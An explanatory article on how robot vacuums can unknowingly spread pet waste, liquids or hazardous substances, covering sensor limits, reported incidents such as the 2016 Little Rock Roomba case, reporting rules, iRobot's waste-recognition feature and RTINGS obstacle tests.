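# How household robots should respond when they may be making an unseen mess worse

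## What does it mean to make an unseen mess worse?

A robot vacuum steers itself around a home to clean the floors, usually on a schedule and often while everyone is out or asleep. Its sensors and software can detect furniture, stairs, loose grit and, on newer models, socks and cables, but not everything that ends up on a floor. If the robot treats a soft, wet or poisonous substance as ordinary floor, it can carry the substance from room to room while all its readings look normal.

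Pet waste is the standard example. Suppose a dog is ill on the kitchen floor at night, an hour before a scheduled cleaning run. The robot drives over the pile. Its brushes pick up some of the waste and fling some aside, its wheels track it across the tiles, and a damp mop, if the robot has one, smears it into a film. Nothing has blocked the robot's way, so its route planner sends it on into the hall and the living room.

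In the morning the app shows a finished job. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, defines "total area cleaned" in *What is a Clean Map™ Report?* as the area the robot has covered while cleaning. The map colours that area light green, including the smeared tiles. Elsewhere in its help pages, iRobot accurately describes the app's chart as showing the area cleaned by the Roomba "from its own perspective", and a symbol beside each run marks it as completed successfully, cancelled or interrupted by an error. According to *Robotic vacuum cleaners*, an explainer in the engineering magazine Ingenia, accidents like this made robot vacuums notorious online in 2016; the best-known one happened in Arkansas.

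### How a floor robot works

Early robot vacuums followed a few rules: drive straight, turn after hitting something, follow a wall, spiral outwards. They cleaned some corners several times and missed other areas. Manufacturers then added simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which the robot builds a map of the home while working out its own position on it. According to Ingenia, this lets the software track which parts of the floor the robot has cleaned and which remain. Motion sensors and wheel counters estimate the robot's position between fixes on the map. *Sensor breakdown* (Hartwell, 2022), an article by the technology chief of a sensor maker, describes how these sensors help the robot avoid covering the same ground twice and resume where it left off after recharging.

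According to Roborock's manual, the Saros 20, a vacuum-and-mop robot, traces the edges of each room, fills in the middle in a zigzag and moves on to the next room. It returns to its dock when the battery runs low or the mop needs washing, and it resumes after recharging. If a job takes less than ten minutes, the robot cleans the whole area again, so in a small bathroom it makes a second pass over whatever it smeared on the first.

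Under a robot vacuum, a side brush sweeps debris inwards, one or two main brushes lift it, and suction carries it into a bin that typically holds about 0.6 litres. Many robots also mop, with pads or a roller. *iRobot's New Roombas Can Clean Carpets 3x Deeper Than Older Models* (Davis, 2026) describes a $1,200 Roomba whose dock washes the mop in water at 176 degrees Fahrenheit (80 Celsius) and refills the robot before every clean. The mop roller lifts and covers itself before the robot drives onto carpet. These features do a good deal to stop the robot from spreading ordinary dirt, but they help less with a pile of soft waste, because washing the mop doesn't clean the brushes and tyres, which touch the carpet whether or not the mop does.

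### What the sensors can and cannot register

*Obstacle Avoidance*, Lanctot's guide to the robot vacuum tests at the review site RTINGS, sorts obstacle sensors into five types. High-end robots combine several of them.

| Sensor | What it responds to | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bumper | Contact with something heavy enough to push it in | Anything soft or low, and contact with waste is already too late |
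| Infrared and other simple light sensors | Large objects at close range | Small objects, stains, liquids |
| Lidar (laser ranging) | Distance to surfaces, from the timing of laser reflections | Small objects, unless the resolution is high; anything below the beam |
| 3D structured light | The shape and texture of whatever lies ahead, in fine detail | Films and puddles with almost no shape |
| Camera | Appearance and, with AI software, the kind of object | Dark rooms, unless the robot carries a lamp; objects that the software does not know |

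Lighting and surfaces also complicate this. According to an older Digital Trends article, dark walls could interfere with the lidar on one popular model.

Most of these sensors depend on height. *Robot Perception of Static and Dynamic Objects with an Autonomous Floor Scrubber* (Yan, Schreiberhuber and colleagues, 2020) describes this approach on a professional machine for supermarkets and airports. The scrubber's software fits a nearly flat surface to the depth image from a floor-facing camera and treats anything that rises far enough above it as an obstacle. The method finds objects as small as 2 cm at distances under 1.3 m. Puddles and smears do not stick up, so the team wrote a separate program to look for dirt.

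Detecting an object is also different from recognising it. A robot that only detects a lump can steer around it, but can't tell whether it is pet waste or a shoe. Lanctot explains that the robot should give pet waste plenty of clearance, but would leave large areas of floor uncleaned if it gave every obstacle that much. Makers are therefore interested in cameras and trained AI models, which can identify the object.

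Other sensors measure the robot's own state. iRobot says its Create 3, an educational robot based on the Roomba, has four downward-facing cliff sensors, sensors for the electric current in each wheel, wheel encoders and an optical sensor that tracks movement over the floor, besides a bumper and seven pairs of infrared proximity sensors. According to *Announcing the iRobot® Create® 3 Educational Robot*, the software uses them to detect slipping wheels, stalls, a wheel dropping over an edge and "kidnaps", meaning that somebody has picked the robot up. Hartwell adds pressure sensors that estimate how full the bin is and temperature sensors that detect an overheating brush motor. Wet waste could plausibly affect several of these readings, since a fouled tyre may slip and a clogged brush is harder to turn. But the software treats such readings as driving or maintenance problems, and the usual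 remedy for a slipping wheel is to free it.

### How a mess goes unseen

A robot's *perception design* is the set of things its makers built its sensors and software to register. An *unseen mess* is one that the robot does not register as a mess. This can happen in three ways.

Sometimes none of a robot's sensors can detect the mess. If a robot has a bumper, infrared and lidar but no camera, clear liquid on a tiled floor changes none of its readings, so better software would not help.

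Sometimes a sensor does respond, but the software ignores or misinterprets the signal. The Roomba's dirt sensor, for example, is a piezoelectric crystal, which produces a small electrical pulse whenever something strikes it. Explain that Stuff, drawing on iRobot's patents, describes how bits of dirt hitting the crystal set off a burst of pulses. According to iRobot's *What Is Dirt Detect™ Technology?*, the robot then works harder on the same area until the sensor detects fewer particles. This is the right response to sand, but the robot treats every high count as a sign that the spot needs more cleaning, and for some kinds of debris more cleaning is the worst thing it could do.

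A robot can also recognise a mess without detecting that it is spreading it. Its camera might correctly label a pile on the second pass, after a wheel has already gone through it on the first. The robot then steers around the pile, and perhaps marks it on the map, but keeps tracking unseen waste across the next room. The Roborock manual lists navigation sensors at front and rear, a wall sensor, and cliff and carpet sensors underneath, but it doesn't describe any of them as checking the floor the robot has just cleaned. Yan and colleagues considered turbidity sensors, which dishwashers use to measure how cloudy the water is, but dropped the idea because they wanted robots that anticipate dirt instead of reacting to it. That seems sensible for planning a cleaning schedule, though a sensor that reacts to dirt could reveal a trail. Some robots now give owners more detailed reports. Dyson's app,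 for example, lists stains detected and obstacles met as well as coverage, but it can't list a stain the robot failed to detect.

An *anomaly* is a departure from what the robot's model of normal operation predicts, whether or not it does any harm. A rug tassel caught in the brush is an anomaly, but mostly a nuisance. Driving through soft waste may not be an anomaly if the wheels grip and the motors run as usual. A robot that stopped at every anomaly would therefore stop for many tassels and could still miss the waste.

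An input is *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike the data a system was trained on, which makes the system's outputs less reliable. Ingenia mentions object detectors trained on thousands of images of common household obstacles. A pile that a wheel has flattened on a patterned rug, lit by the robot's lamp, may resemble few of those images, so the software may mislabel it or fail to detect it.

The third term, *negative side effect*, describes the damage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines it as an undesired effect of a system's actions that occurs in addition to the intended effects. The paper's explanation applies to the vacuum, which may be doing its task perfectly, judged by the information it has, because its model leaves out the part of the world it is damaging. The paper also distinguishes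 observing an effect from recognising it as bad. In its example, a robot registers the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that people dislike scratches. Side effects are also harder to identify at the design stage, according to the paper, when they do not stop the system from finishing its task. Smearing is hard to identify for this reason, because a robot can spread waste over forty square metres and still complete its run, whereas a robot jammed on a sock fails visibly and gets reported.

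### What cleaning does to different messes

Whether a robot makes an unseen mess worse depends on what is on the floor. Each pass over dry crumbs, dust, hair or sand leaves less behind, and a robot that mistakes spilled rice for gravel does no harm by sweeping it up.

A cleaning robot's brushes and wheels spread soft waste, liquids, paint and fine powder over a larger area. Manufacturers warn against using their robots on such messes. Narwal's *What liquids should I avoid with this appliance?* tells owners to keep its robot away from pet faeces and urine because of smearing, sensor damage and bacterial contamination, and to wipe up spilled drinks by hand. In a Roomba manual, iRobot rules out using the robot on spills of bleach, paint or other chemicals, "or anything wet". Roborock requires a floor free of water and forbids printer toner, hot ash and petrol.

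All these warnings are for the owner, and they rely on someone having looked at the floor shortly before the robot starts. Roborock asks owners to follow the robot on its first run and watch for problems, but after that, according to the manual, it will clean by itself. During a run at three in the morning, nobody is there to check the floor for the forbidden substances, and the robot can avoid only those it was designed to detect.

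A few messes become dangerous when a machine cleans them. Narwal warns that petrol can cause a battery fire or explosion. Rodent droppings are a less obvious danger. *How to Clean Up After Rodents*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, advises against vacuuming or sweeping them because this can put tiny droplets containing viruses into the air. The safe method is to soak them in disinfectant for several minutes and wipe them up with paper towels. Mouse droppings are small and, once dry, hard, so a dirt sensor that counts impacts would most likely count them as grit and send the robot over the spot again.

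Spilled mercury, for instance from an old thermometer or barometer, is the clearest case because the official advice identifies cleaning as the hazard. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *What to Do If You Spill More Mercury* says never to use a vacuum cleaner, which puts mercury into the air and increases people's exposure, or a broom, which breaks the mercury into smaller droplets and spreads them. A 2009 sheet, *What NEVER to Do When Cleaning Up a Mercury Spill*, explains that the smaller droplets settle throughout the area, evaporate faster and are harder to collect, so people in the room are more likely to breathe high levels of vapour. The EPA also tells people not to walk around in shoes that might carry mercury. A floor robot would break all three rules because it has suction, brushes and wheels.

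The damage also differs in how far anyone can undo it. Saisubramanian and colleagues count a side effect as reversible if the machine or someone else can put it right, as a painter can with a marked wall. A smear on tiles is reversible, though cleaning it may take an unpleasant morning. Paint trodden into a wool carpet may be irreversible, and a child's inhalation of mercury vapour certainly is.

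### Halt, continue or ask

A robot that has some hint of trouble can *halt*, continue on its planned route, or ask a person. Halting means that it stops where it is and switches off its brushes, suction and mop.

Halting is different from returning to the dock. A floor robot normally drives back to its dock when it finishes a job or its battery runs low, and if its wheels are dirty, it leaves a fresh trail across the house. The EPA's advice about contaminated shoes applies directly to this situation. But halting can also be a mistake. If the hint came from a rug tassel, the owner comes home to a half-cleaned floor and a robot in the middle of the hallway. If it came from a puddle, the robot has stopped in the liquid, and Narwal, for example, says its robot is not waterproof.

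A robot that gets an odd reading is right to continue on most runs, because most odd readings come from tassels, thresholds and chair legs. But if the dog has been ill that night, continuing spreads one dirty patch across several rooms.

Asking the owner what to do works only if someone is there to answer. According to Roborock, when a Saros 20 reports an error, a light flashes red, a notification appears in the app and a voice alert may sound. The robot's do-not-disturb period runs from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. by default, and owners can have the voice turned down during those hours. After ten minutes in a fault state, the robot goes to sleep. A question sent at 3 a.m. would probably go unread until morning, so any rule for asking needs a second rule for what the robot does before the answer comes. The robot also needs a signal that prompts it to ask, and a robot without a camera gets none from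 clear liquid on a tiled floor.

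## What has gone wrong in homes?

The robot in the Arkansas accident was a Roomba owned by Jesse Newton, who lived in Little Rock with his family and a puppy, Evie. Newton described the night in a Facebook post in August 2016, about a week later.

Mic's *Here's a Viral Facebook Post About a Roomba Spreading Poop* quotes Newton's post at length. The family's Roomba ran at 1:30 every morning, while they slept. Some time between midnight and 1:30, their dog, Evie, defecated on the living-room rug. The robot started on schedule, drove through the pile and kept cleaning. At 3 a.m. Newton's four-year-old son climbed into his parents' bed smelling of dog waste. Newton got up, felt grit on the living-room floor and found the robot in the middle of it, caked in waste. Its green light was on, giving no sign of a problem.

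A Roomba spread faeces over a home's floorboards, furniture legs, carpets, rugs and toy boxes, according to ABC11's *Man shares horrifying tale after Roomba vacuum tracks poop across home* (2016). Its wheels had a chequered surface for better grip, and the owner, Newton, wrote that they left trails 25 feet (nearly 8 metres) long all over the house. The robot's green light presumably showed the state of the machine. It could not indicate whether the floor was clean, because Roombas at the time had no sensor or software for detecting faeces, according to Fox News' *The strange tale of the Roomba 'pooptastrophe'*.

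Newton told NBC New York that other owners should stop the robot at once and not let it finish the cycle. If someone had stopped his while it was on the rug, only the rug and the robot would have been dirty. Instead, the robot kept running for up to an hour and a half. A rug shampooer failed to save the rug, and Newton destroyed the Roomba by soaking it in the bath without taking out its batteries. Hammacher Schlemmer, the shop that had sold it, replaced it under a lifetime warranty after he explained what had happened.

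### iRobot's reply and other owners

Gizmodo's *Creators of the Roomba Admit That It Smears Shit Around People's Homes* reprints an iRobot spokesman's answer when the Guardian asked about the case: "Quite honestly, we see this a lot." He said the company generally told people to try not to schedule the vacuum if they knew their dogs might make such a mess. Its engineers knew of the problem but did not yet have a solution.

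The advice is sound but limited, and it is hard for an owner to follow. Newton did not know that Evie would have an accident that night, so following the advice would have meant giving up night runs until the puppy was reliably house-trained. Much of a robot vacuum's appeal is also that it can run while everybody sleeps.

Other owners came forward after Newton's post. A neuroscientist whom the Guardian identified only as Becca said it had happened to her between five and ten times in two years. Waste got stuck in the wheel treads and all the brushes. Once, she said, the robot left a big asterisk on the floor because it "was going in zigzags trying to get the spot". That pattern would fit a dirt sensor responding to the waste and sending the robot back over it, although Becca didn't say which model she had.

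Jezebel's *Beware the Foul, Home-Trashing Alliance of Roomba and Pet Poop* repeats two more accounts from the Guardian. A man with a pug reported three recent incidents, one severe. A woman with four cats was happy with her Roomba except when it caught an occasional stray dropping, and even then it usually soiled only a small area. Her experience may well be more typical, since cat droppings are often small and firm.

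The Ringer argued in 2016 that iRobot had no design failure to fix, because the vacuum had "worked as advertised" and the dog had caused the trouble. The article contrasted the case with exploding phones, where the manufacturer had probably made an error, and asked whether iRobot should also develop detectors for cat vomit and spilled chili. It noted that Newton wasn't blaming the company either. The Ringer has a point about detectors, since building a separate one for every substance would be an endless job. But a robot can work as advertised and still be badly designed for a house with a puppy. iRobot seems to have later treated the problem as one of design. *Roomba's New Design Update Should Help Pet Owners Avoid A "Pooptastrophe"* (Funnell, 2021) reports on a later model that the company built to recognise and avoid pet waste.

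More accounts followed, some involving better robots. The Asian Age's *Automated floor cleaner goes over dog poop; wrecks havoc in the house* describes a similar accident that an owner, Ryan Landy, posted about. In D Magazine, a writer recalls a friend in Keller, Texas, who often upgrades robot vacuums. One of the friend's most expensive models ran into a large pool of dog diarrhoea and, because it followed a planned route, spread the mess as evenly as it would have cleaned, in straight, slightly overlapping lines.

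In another story from the same article, a man came home to a terrible smell and the sound of a motor. His Roomba was under the bed, where his dog had defecated. It was stuck against the wall, but its brushes were still turning and flicking waste onto the underside of the mattress.

These are anecdotes, some of them second-hand and told for laughs. But people with different homes and different robots describe the same basic mechanism.

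### The sleeper in South Korea

In early 2015, a robot vacuum in Changwon, South Korea, sucked in its owner's hair, though there was no mess involved. CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015) reports that the 52-year-old woman, whom it calls Mrs Ryu, had lain down on the floor for a nap while the vacuum was running. She told a Korean broadcaster that she looked for the power switch, but the machine kept going and her head began to hurt. She phoned the emergency services from the floor. A firefighter explained that so much hair had gone into the machine that nobody could take it apart without proper equipment. Ryu lost some hair but was otherwise all right.

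The reports disagree on some details. TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015) dates the accident to 3 January and says two paramedics removed the hair, whereas CBS mentions four firefighters and dates its photograph of the rescue to 3 February. TimesLIVE also says the vacuum stopped after a minute. *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (Crowe, 2015) says it took more than a minute. It first identified the robot as a Roomba, but corrected this after iRobot said the robot was not one of its models. Because the maker is unknown, it is hard to say why the robot stopped when it did, though a jammed brush or blocked intake is plausible.

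Hair on a floor is normally dirt that a robot vacuum should pick up, but doing so is dangerous when the hair is still attached to someone. That hardly ever happens in homes where people sleep in beds, but both CBS and TimesLIVE point out that Koreans commonly rest and sleep on the floor. The same behaviour was therefore safe in one kind of home and dangerous in another. It is unknown whether the robot's designers had considered floor-sleeping, but if they had, they still let it pull for a minute, which is a long time.

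An off switch on the robot did not help in either case. Ryu knew at once that something was wrong, because it hurt, but she couldn't switch the robot off. In Little Rock, an adult could have picked the robot up and pressed a button, but nobody was awake.

### Mops, sauces and spilled drinks

Mopping has given household robots new ways to spread messes. Homes & Gardens' *The Dyson Spot+Scrub Ai Excels as a Robot Vacuum* reports on four weeks with one such robot in a house with a dog and children. The reviewer liked it as a vacuum and estimated that it had cut manual vacuuming by more than 90%, but had complaints about its mopping. In set tests, the mop cleared ketchup well but smeared mustard around.

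The wet roller also left a trail of foam, which occasionally set off the robot's stain-removal routine. The robot scrubbed, which presumably left more foam, and repeated the routine until it gave up. Foam is harmless, but the loop resembles Becca's asterisk because the robot reacted to a mark on the floor by doing more of what made it. The same robot made the opposite mistake with scattered cereal, which it treated as an obstacle, often leaving pieces behind.

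Spilled drinks are a problem for most of these machines, which is why their makers warn about wet floors. Consumer Reports bought one that may be an exception, the Eureka J15 Max Ultra, which is supposed to identify liquid spills and clean them up without spreading the liquid or letting it into the dustbin. The magazine wrote that this would be a game-changer if true, which suggests that other robots on sale can't do it.

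Manufacturers have also changed their hardware. According to a Gizmodo review, the Ecovacs Deebot X12 OmniCyclone is essentially a late-2025 model with a shield over the mop roller to keep a dirty mop from dragging across carpet. Customers had probably complained about dirty mops on carpet, though a company might add such a part just to advertise it.

Pet waste remains a problem ten years after Newton's post. The manufacturer eufy, in *Surviving Robot Vacuum Cleaner and Dog Poop Messes*, a page it updated in June 2026, calls such incidents "surprisingly common" in homes with pets and robots. Narwal's *Best Robot Vacuum That Detects and Avoids Pet Waste Automatically* says that even advanced systems can miss waste, for instance in poor light. Both companies sell robots that are meant to avoid it, so they may overstate how common these accidents are. RTINGS, an independent tester, has less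 reason to exaggerate. Its *Ecovacs DEEBOT X9 PRO OMNI Robot Vacuum Review* finds this recent robot's obstacle handling great overall, but concludes that it doesn't avoid pet waste reliably enough to run unattended around accident-prone pets.

### What the official records contain

A search for these accidents in incident databases finds other kinds of problems instead. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms involving AI. A 2024 version of its iRobot page lists one incident, in which gig workers in Venezuela shared images from development versions of a Roomba in closed social media groups. Some images showed people in private settings. In the database's *Incident 842*, hackers reportedly took over the cameras and microphones of Ecovacs robots and broadcast offensive language through the robots.

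The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor. A February 2026 entry, *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), describes a flaw that had exposed the cameras and microphones of about 7,000 robot vacuums. An April entry, *Vorwerk Investigated for Disabling AI Services in Neato Robot Vacuums* (2026), covers an Italian antitrust investigation that followed complaints from owners whose robots had become largely unusable. Nobody was injured in the Vorwerk case, but the OECD counted the loss of the product's usefulness and value as harm, so a ruined carpet could count too.

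Soiled houses don't appear beside these entries, probably for a few reasons. A security flaw affects thousands of devices at once and has an identifiable cause, whereas a soiled house affects one family, who usually clean it up and tell the story afterward. It is also debatable whether an older Roomba that bumped its way around a room counts as AI.

Recall notices are mostly about fire. *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* (2025), from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), covers about 32,660 pool-cleaning robots because a current adapter could overheat. *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) covers about 5,000 more because of their batteries. For indoor robots, eufy's *Anker Innovations Initiate Replacement Program for "22D51" batch of Battery Pack* offers new batteries to owners of certain vacuums. The company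 traced the fault to one week's production in December 2022 and estimated that 0.07% of that batch might overheat. No manufacturer seems to have published a comparable figure for how often its robots spread a mess.

None of these entries and recalls involves a general-purpose home robot, meant to handle dishes and laundry as well as floors. That is weak evidence of safety, because far fewer homes have these robots.

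### What companies have to report

In the United States, section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell the CPSC within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports certain conclusions. The main ones are that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury to the public, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

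A risk of injury can be enough for a recall, even if nobody has been hurt. CPSC's *Vacuum Cleaners* lists a July 2026 recall of about 3,660 cordless vacuums after two reports of batteries overheating or failing to charge, plus 65 from the rest of the world, with no injuries. A house soiled with dog waste would not normally lead to a recall, because the likely harm is a ruined rug rather than an injury. The CPSC includes property damage in its estimate that product-related incidents cost more than $1 trillion a year, but it describes its job as protecting the public from unreasonable risk of injury.

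The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, makes a similar distinction. A manufacturer must notify the authorities without undue delay when it learns that one of its products has caused an accident in which someone died or suffered serious harm to their health, whether injury or illness. It must also notify them if it has reason to believe that a product is dangerous. Newton's son got into bed with waste on him. If a child became seriously ill that way and the manufacturer heard about it, the duty would probably apply. A robot that spread mercury vapour through a flat would be a stronger case. A manufacturer hardly ever has to report a smeared floor that caused no illness or injury.

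The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering damaged homes, since its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property. But the duty to report such incidents falls on providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and an ordinary floor robot is unlikely to be one. An owner may still be able to claim compensation for a ruined rug, but a private claim doesn't create a regulatory record of the accident.

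Consumers can also report unsafe products to the CPSC, and the US government publishes those reports. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports about soiled houses depends on how many owners consider a fouled carpet a safety matter. Newton shared his story on Facebook and with the shop.

### How often does it happen?

Nobody outside the companies can say how often a household robot spreads a mess in ordinary runs. Calculating this *base rate*, the frequency before considering any alarm, requires the number of accidents and the number of runs, and neither is public.

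If Becca's robot ran every night for two years, it made about 730 runs, and the five to ten accidents she reported would mean one in every 73 to 146 runs. If it ran less often, the rate was higher. But the Guardian quoted her because she had an unusual number of accidents to describe, so her rate is probably near the high end for homes.

iRobot's "a lot" is compatible with a much lower rate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a million robots each run 200 times a year and that one run in 100,000 ends in a smeared floor. That makes 2,000 soiled homes a year, easily enough to keep a customer service department busy, from a rate around a thousand times lower than Becca's. The difference matters a great deal for any robot that is supposed to stop when it suspects trouble. Becca might put up with several needless stops for each real accident avoided, while an owner without pets would soon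 turn the feature off.

The published cases are also a skewed sample. People shared Newton's post more than 220,000 times in three days, by ABC11's count, because it was funny and the damage was complete. People don't post about a robot that smears a small patch by the back door or drives past a pile without touching it. Several of the other 2016 accounts surfaced only because a newspaper looked for them after Newton's became famous.

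The sample is also skewed towards messes that people can see or smell. Owners will find dog waste by breakfast, but a thin film of urine on a pale floor may dry before anybody notices it, and a family might never learn that their robot swept up mouse droppings behind the fridge. Owners are therefore least likely to report some of the more dangerous substances.

Manufacturers have the best data, including run histories, error codes and customer support calls, but they keep most of it private. Even their records would undercount these incidents, since the manufacturer could have recorded the run in Newton's home as a completed job unless he phoned to complain.

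## Can a robot be taught to recognise every mess?

iRobot spent more than five years looking for a way to keep its robots out of pet waste. Colin Angle, then its chief executive, told CNN Business that power cords were the obstacle that most often defeated a Roomba, but that pet waste was the "most spectacularly bad" one, as DesignTAXI reported. The solution iRobot settled on, which several competitors also use, was to add the mess to a list of things the robot can recognise.

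### From smell sensors to Play-Doh

iRobot first tried sensors that did not need a camera. According to DesignTAXI, these included capacitive sensors, which can measure pressure, and olfactory sensors, which detect odours. The pressure sensors probably failed because they had to touch the pile, and by then a wheel or brush was about to touch it too. The olfactory sensors probably failed because a smell fills a room and doesn't show the robot where the pile is. Either sensor might still have helped a robot notice that it had already hit something, but iRobot was trying to prevent the contact.

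iRobot then turned to a camera and image-recognition software. To build the library of photographs the software needed, employees contributed pictures of their own pets' waste from different angles, and the company photographed fakes made from Play-Doh, a children's modelling clay (Del Castillo, 2021, *Good News*). Angle said iRobot had made "many, many thousands" of these models, according to Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop*.

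Software of this kind learns from labelled pictures. It guesses what each one shows, and a training program slightly adjusts its internal numbers to make wrong guesses less likely. After enough pictures, it can score a new camera image for how much it resembles pet waste. If the score passes a threshold, the robot steers well clear. A low threshold makes the robot also avoid dark socks and dog toys, leaving the floor around them dirty, while a high one makes it drive through any pile that looks a little unusual. Clay models of pet waste help with training because a company can make them in any shape and put them on any floor, but unlike real waste, clay doesn't run at the edges or soak into a rug.

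The resulting robot, the Roomba j7+, went on sale in September 2021 for about $850, including a dock that empties the robot's bin. When it recognises waste, it drives around the pile and sends the owner a photograph, according to Del Castillo.

The j7+ also photographs obstacles it does not recognise. Popular Science reported that the owner can tell it through the app to go ahead or take another path, and that iRobot said the robot would remember the answer. The Robot Report described this as making owners part of the training process, since their answers teach each robot about the obstacles in its home. This extends the list beyond what iRobot's staff thought to photograph. But the robot can only ask about objects it notices, and a film of urine on tiles hardly looks like an object.

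### What iRobot promises

iRobot backed the feature with a guarantee, the Pet Owner Official Promise, or POOP. If the robot ran into pet waste, the company would replace it. Angle said this was a way of conveying "our conviction that we have this one under control".

According to iRobot's *Introducing our promise to you & your pets*, the American offer lasts one year from purchase, covers only a replacement robot and applies only to solid cat or dog waste. The terms for Britain and eight other European countries exclude non-solid waste, waste from other animals, hairballs and vomit. They also rule out payment for damaged carpets and floors, or for cleaning them. To claim, an owner needs proof of purchase, the serial number and pictures of the soiled robot.

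Under these terms, Jesse Newton would have received a new Roomba but nothing for his rug, and the owner in Texas whose robot spread diarrhoea would have received nothing.

In Australia and New Zealand, iRobot also requires owners to report an accident within seven days, covers refurbished robots for six months instead of a year, and voids the promise if the owner runs the robot with waste avoidance turned off. According to a footnote on iRobot's Australian promise page, recognition isn't active during a mapping run, when the robot learns the layout of the home, so the owner has to clear the floor of waste and cables first.

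The exclusions are understandable, since a company has to limit its costs, but they also show where iRobot was unwilling to rely on its software. It covered firm piles when recognition was switched on and the robot was not mapping, but excluded soft waste, which spreads furthest.

In December 2025, iRobot entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which under American law lets a company keep operating while it restructures its debts. WBUR (2025) reported that iRobot expected no disruption to customer programmes or product support, and a notice on the company's Finnish site said that its warranty commitments would continue. In January, iRobot (2026) announced that Picea, its main contract manufacturer and a lender, had acquired the whole company.

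The terms of the promise stayed on iRobot's websites after the company changed owners. They were still on the British site in February 2026, the American site in May and the Australian site in the middle of the year. The Australian version covers ten models, the British one only the j7 and j7+. iRobot does not seem to have published how many robots it has replaced under the promise, a number that would give a minimum for how often the recognition fails.

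It is less clear that the promise covers the newest robots. iRobot released eight models in May 2026, topped by the 775, and the Max 875 Combo followed around the start of September, according to Tom's Guide's *iRobot's new flagship Roomba creates an airtight seal with your carpet*. The Australian terms list neither the 775 nor the Max 875. On its British product page, *Roomba® Max 875 Combo Robot + AutoWash™ Dock*, iRobot claims that the robot recognises and avoids more than 300 types of household obstacle, such as slippers, cables and toys. The page mentions neither pet waste nor the promise. The Max 875 may well recognise waste, as older Roombas do, but a buyer cannot tell from that page.

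Not every recent Roomba has the feature. The Plus 405 Combo, which lists for $800, has no modern obstacle-avoidance sensors, according to Vacuum Wars' *Roomba Plus 405 Combo Robot Vacuum Review*.

### Spills and stains

Liquids need a different approach because they have almost no height. A robot with stain detection uses its camera to look for marks on the floor. If it drives into a puddle with its brushes and suction running, the side brush flings the liquid about and the suction pulls it into a bin designed for dust. To avoid this, the robot would have to stop or lift its brushes and turn off the suction before it reached the puddle, then soak up the liquid with the mop. It would also have to wash the mop before using it anywhere else.

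Dyson's Spot+Scrub Ai tackled a sticky stain in a sensible order, according to a product review reposted on longform.social. The reviewer spread half a teaspoon of raspberry jelly on the floor and let it sit. The robot appeared to avoid the jelly while it mopped the rest of the room. It then returned to its dock, washed its roller, drove straight to the stain and made three passes over it. Leaving the jelly until last kept the robot from dragging a sticky roller through the whole room. It removed most of the jelly but left streaks and small spots, which the reviewer cleaned up by hand.

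The robot seems to be worse at checking its work. RTINGS' *Dyson Spot+Scrub Ai Robot Vacuum Review* (2026) finds that it detects stains but does not go back to check that they are gone. In the Homes & Gardens test, however, the same robot repeatedly returned to foam that its own roller had left. Both findings could be right, because the software may react to any mark the camera picks up without tracking whether a particular stain has gone.

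Eureka makes a bolder claim, that its J15 Max Ultra can clean up spilled drinks without spreading them. In Consumer Reports' *The Eureka J15 Max Ultra Is Not the Wet Spill Zapper*, testers spilled water and dark soda on one square foot of laboratory floor and sent the robot to clean an area of 43 square feet (4 square metres) around the spill.

Eureka's website said that spills had to be 1.5 mm thick for the best results, so the testers switched to a seasoning sauce, which spreads more slowly than water, and poured a puddle deeper than that. A Eureka representative then told them that the spill should also cover at least 3 cm by 3 cm, so they added enough sauce to go well beyond the minimum. The robot left the floor stained after several cleaning sessions.

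The minimum area is a minor restriction, since a puddle of that size and depth holds about a quarter of a teaspoon. The minimum depth matters more, because a 250 ml glass of water spread 1.5 mm deep covers a patch about 40 cm square, and if it spreads further, it becomes shallower than Eureka recommends. Urine on a smooth floor would behave similarly.

This was a preliminary test of one robot. The stains could have remained because the camera missed the sauce, which would require better detection, or because the camera found it and the mop failed to remove it, which would require a better mop.

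RTINGS' *Ecovacs DEEBOT T80 OMNI Robot Vacuum Review* (2026) rates the robot excellent at removing stains and says it can pick up small wet stains, but warns that large amounts of liquid could damage it.

### How RTINGS tests obstacle avoidance

Jakab (2025) explains in *Test Bench 1.0 Changelog* that RTINGS added an obstacle test in April 2025 to check manufacturers' claims. In the set-up Lanctot describes, carpet covers half of a test room, and the robot starts from a dock against the far wall. A pair of shoes, a sock, an extension cord, a steel pet bowl and a deposit of fake pet waste lie on the bare floor. Another pair of shoes, another sock, a USB cable and a second deposit lie on the carpet. Each deposit is a long piece resting on a short one. Every object is in the same place for every robot.

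The robot makes three runs. Testers record whether it avoids each object and whether they have to intervene, and the worst run determines the score. Avoidance and intervention on the bare floor each count for 28% of the total, and the same two measures on carpet each count for 20%. The last 4% is a bonus for always avoiding pet waste.

A robot that touches the waste loses more than the bonus, because any contact also counts as an intervention. But its total can still be high. If the score is proportional to the weights, a robot that hit one deposit in its worst run and avoided everything else would get about 8.5 out of 10. For someone with a puppy, the separate line on pet waste is a better guide than the total.

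RTINGS also counts an intervention whenever a robot notifies the tester that it needs help. This makes sense for buyers who are tired of freeing robots from cables, but it creates the wrong incentive for unseen messes, because a robot that stops beside a possible mess and sends an alert gets the same mark as one that has sucked up a sock. The test also doesn't show whether a robot would stop after touching waste or carry on through the house, because testers remove the waste as soon as the robot touches it.

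Version 1.1 of the tests partly fills this gap. When RTINGS updated its Dyson review to this version in July 2026, it added tests of stain scrubbing, stain smearing and the water left on the floor. The smearing test reports the average contamination of clean areas as a percentage, which comes close to measuring how much worse a robot makes a mess. But it applies only to mops and stains, and the obstacle test kept the same measures, including the yes-or-no result for pet waste.

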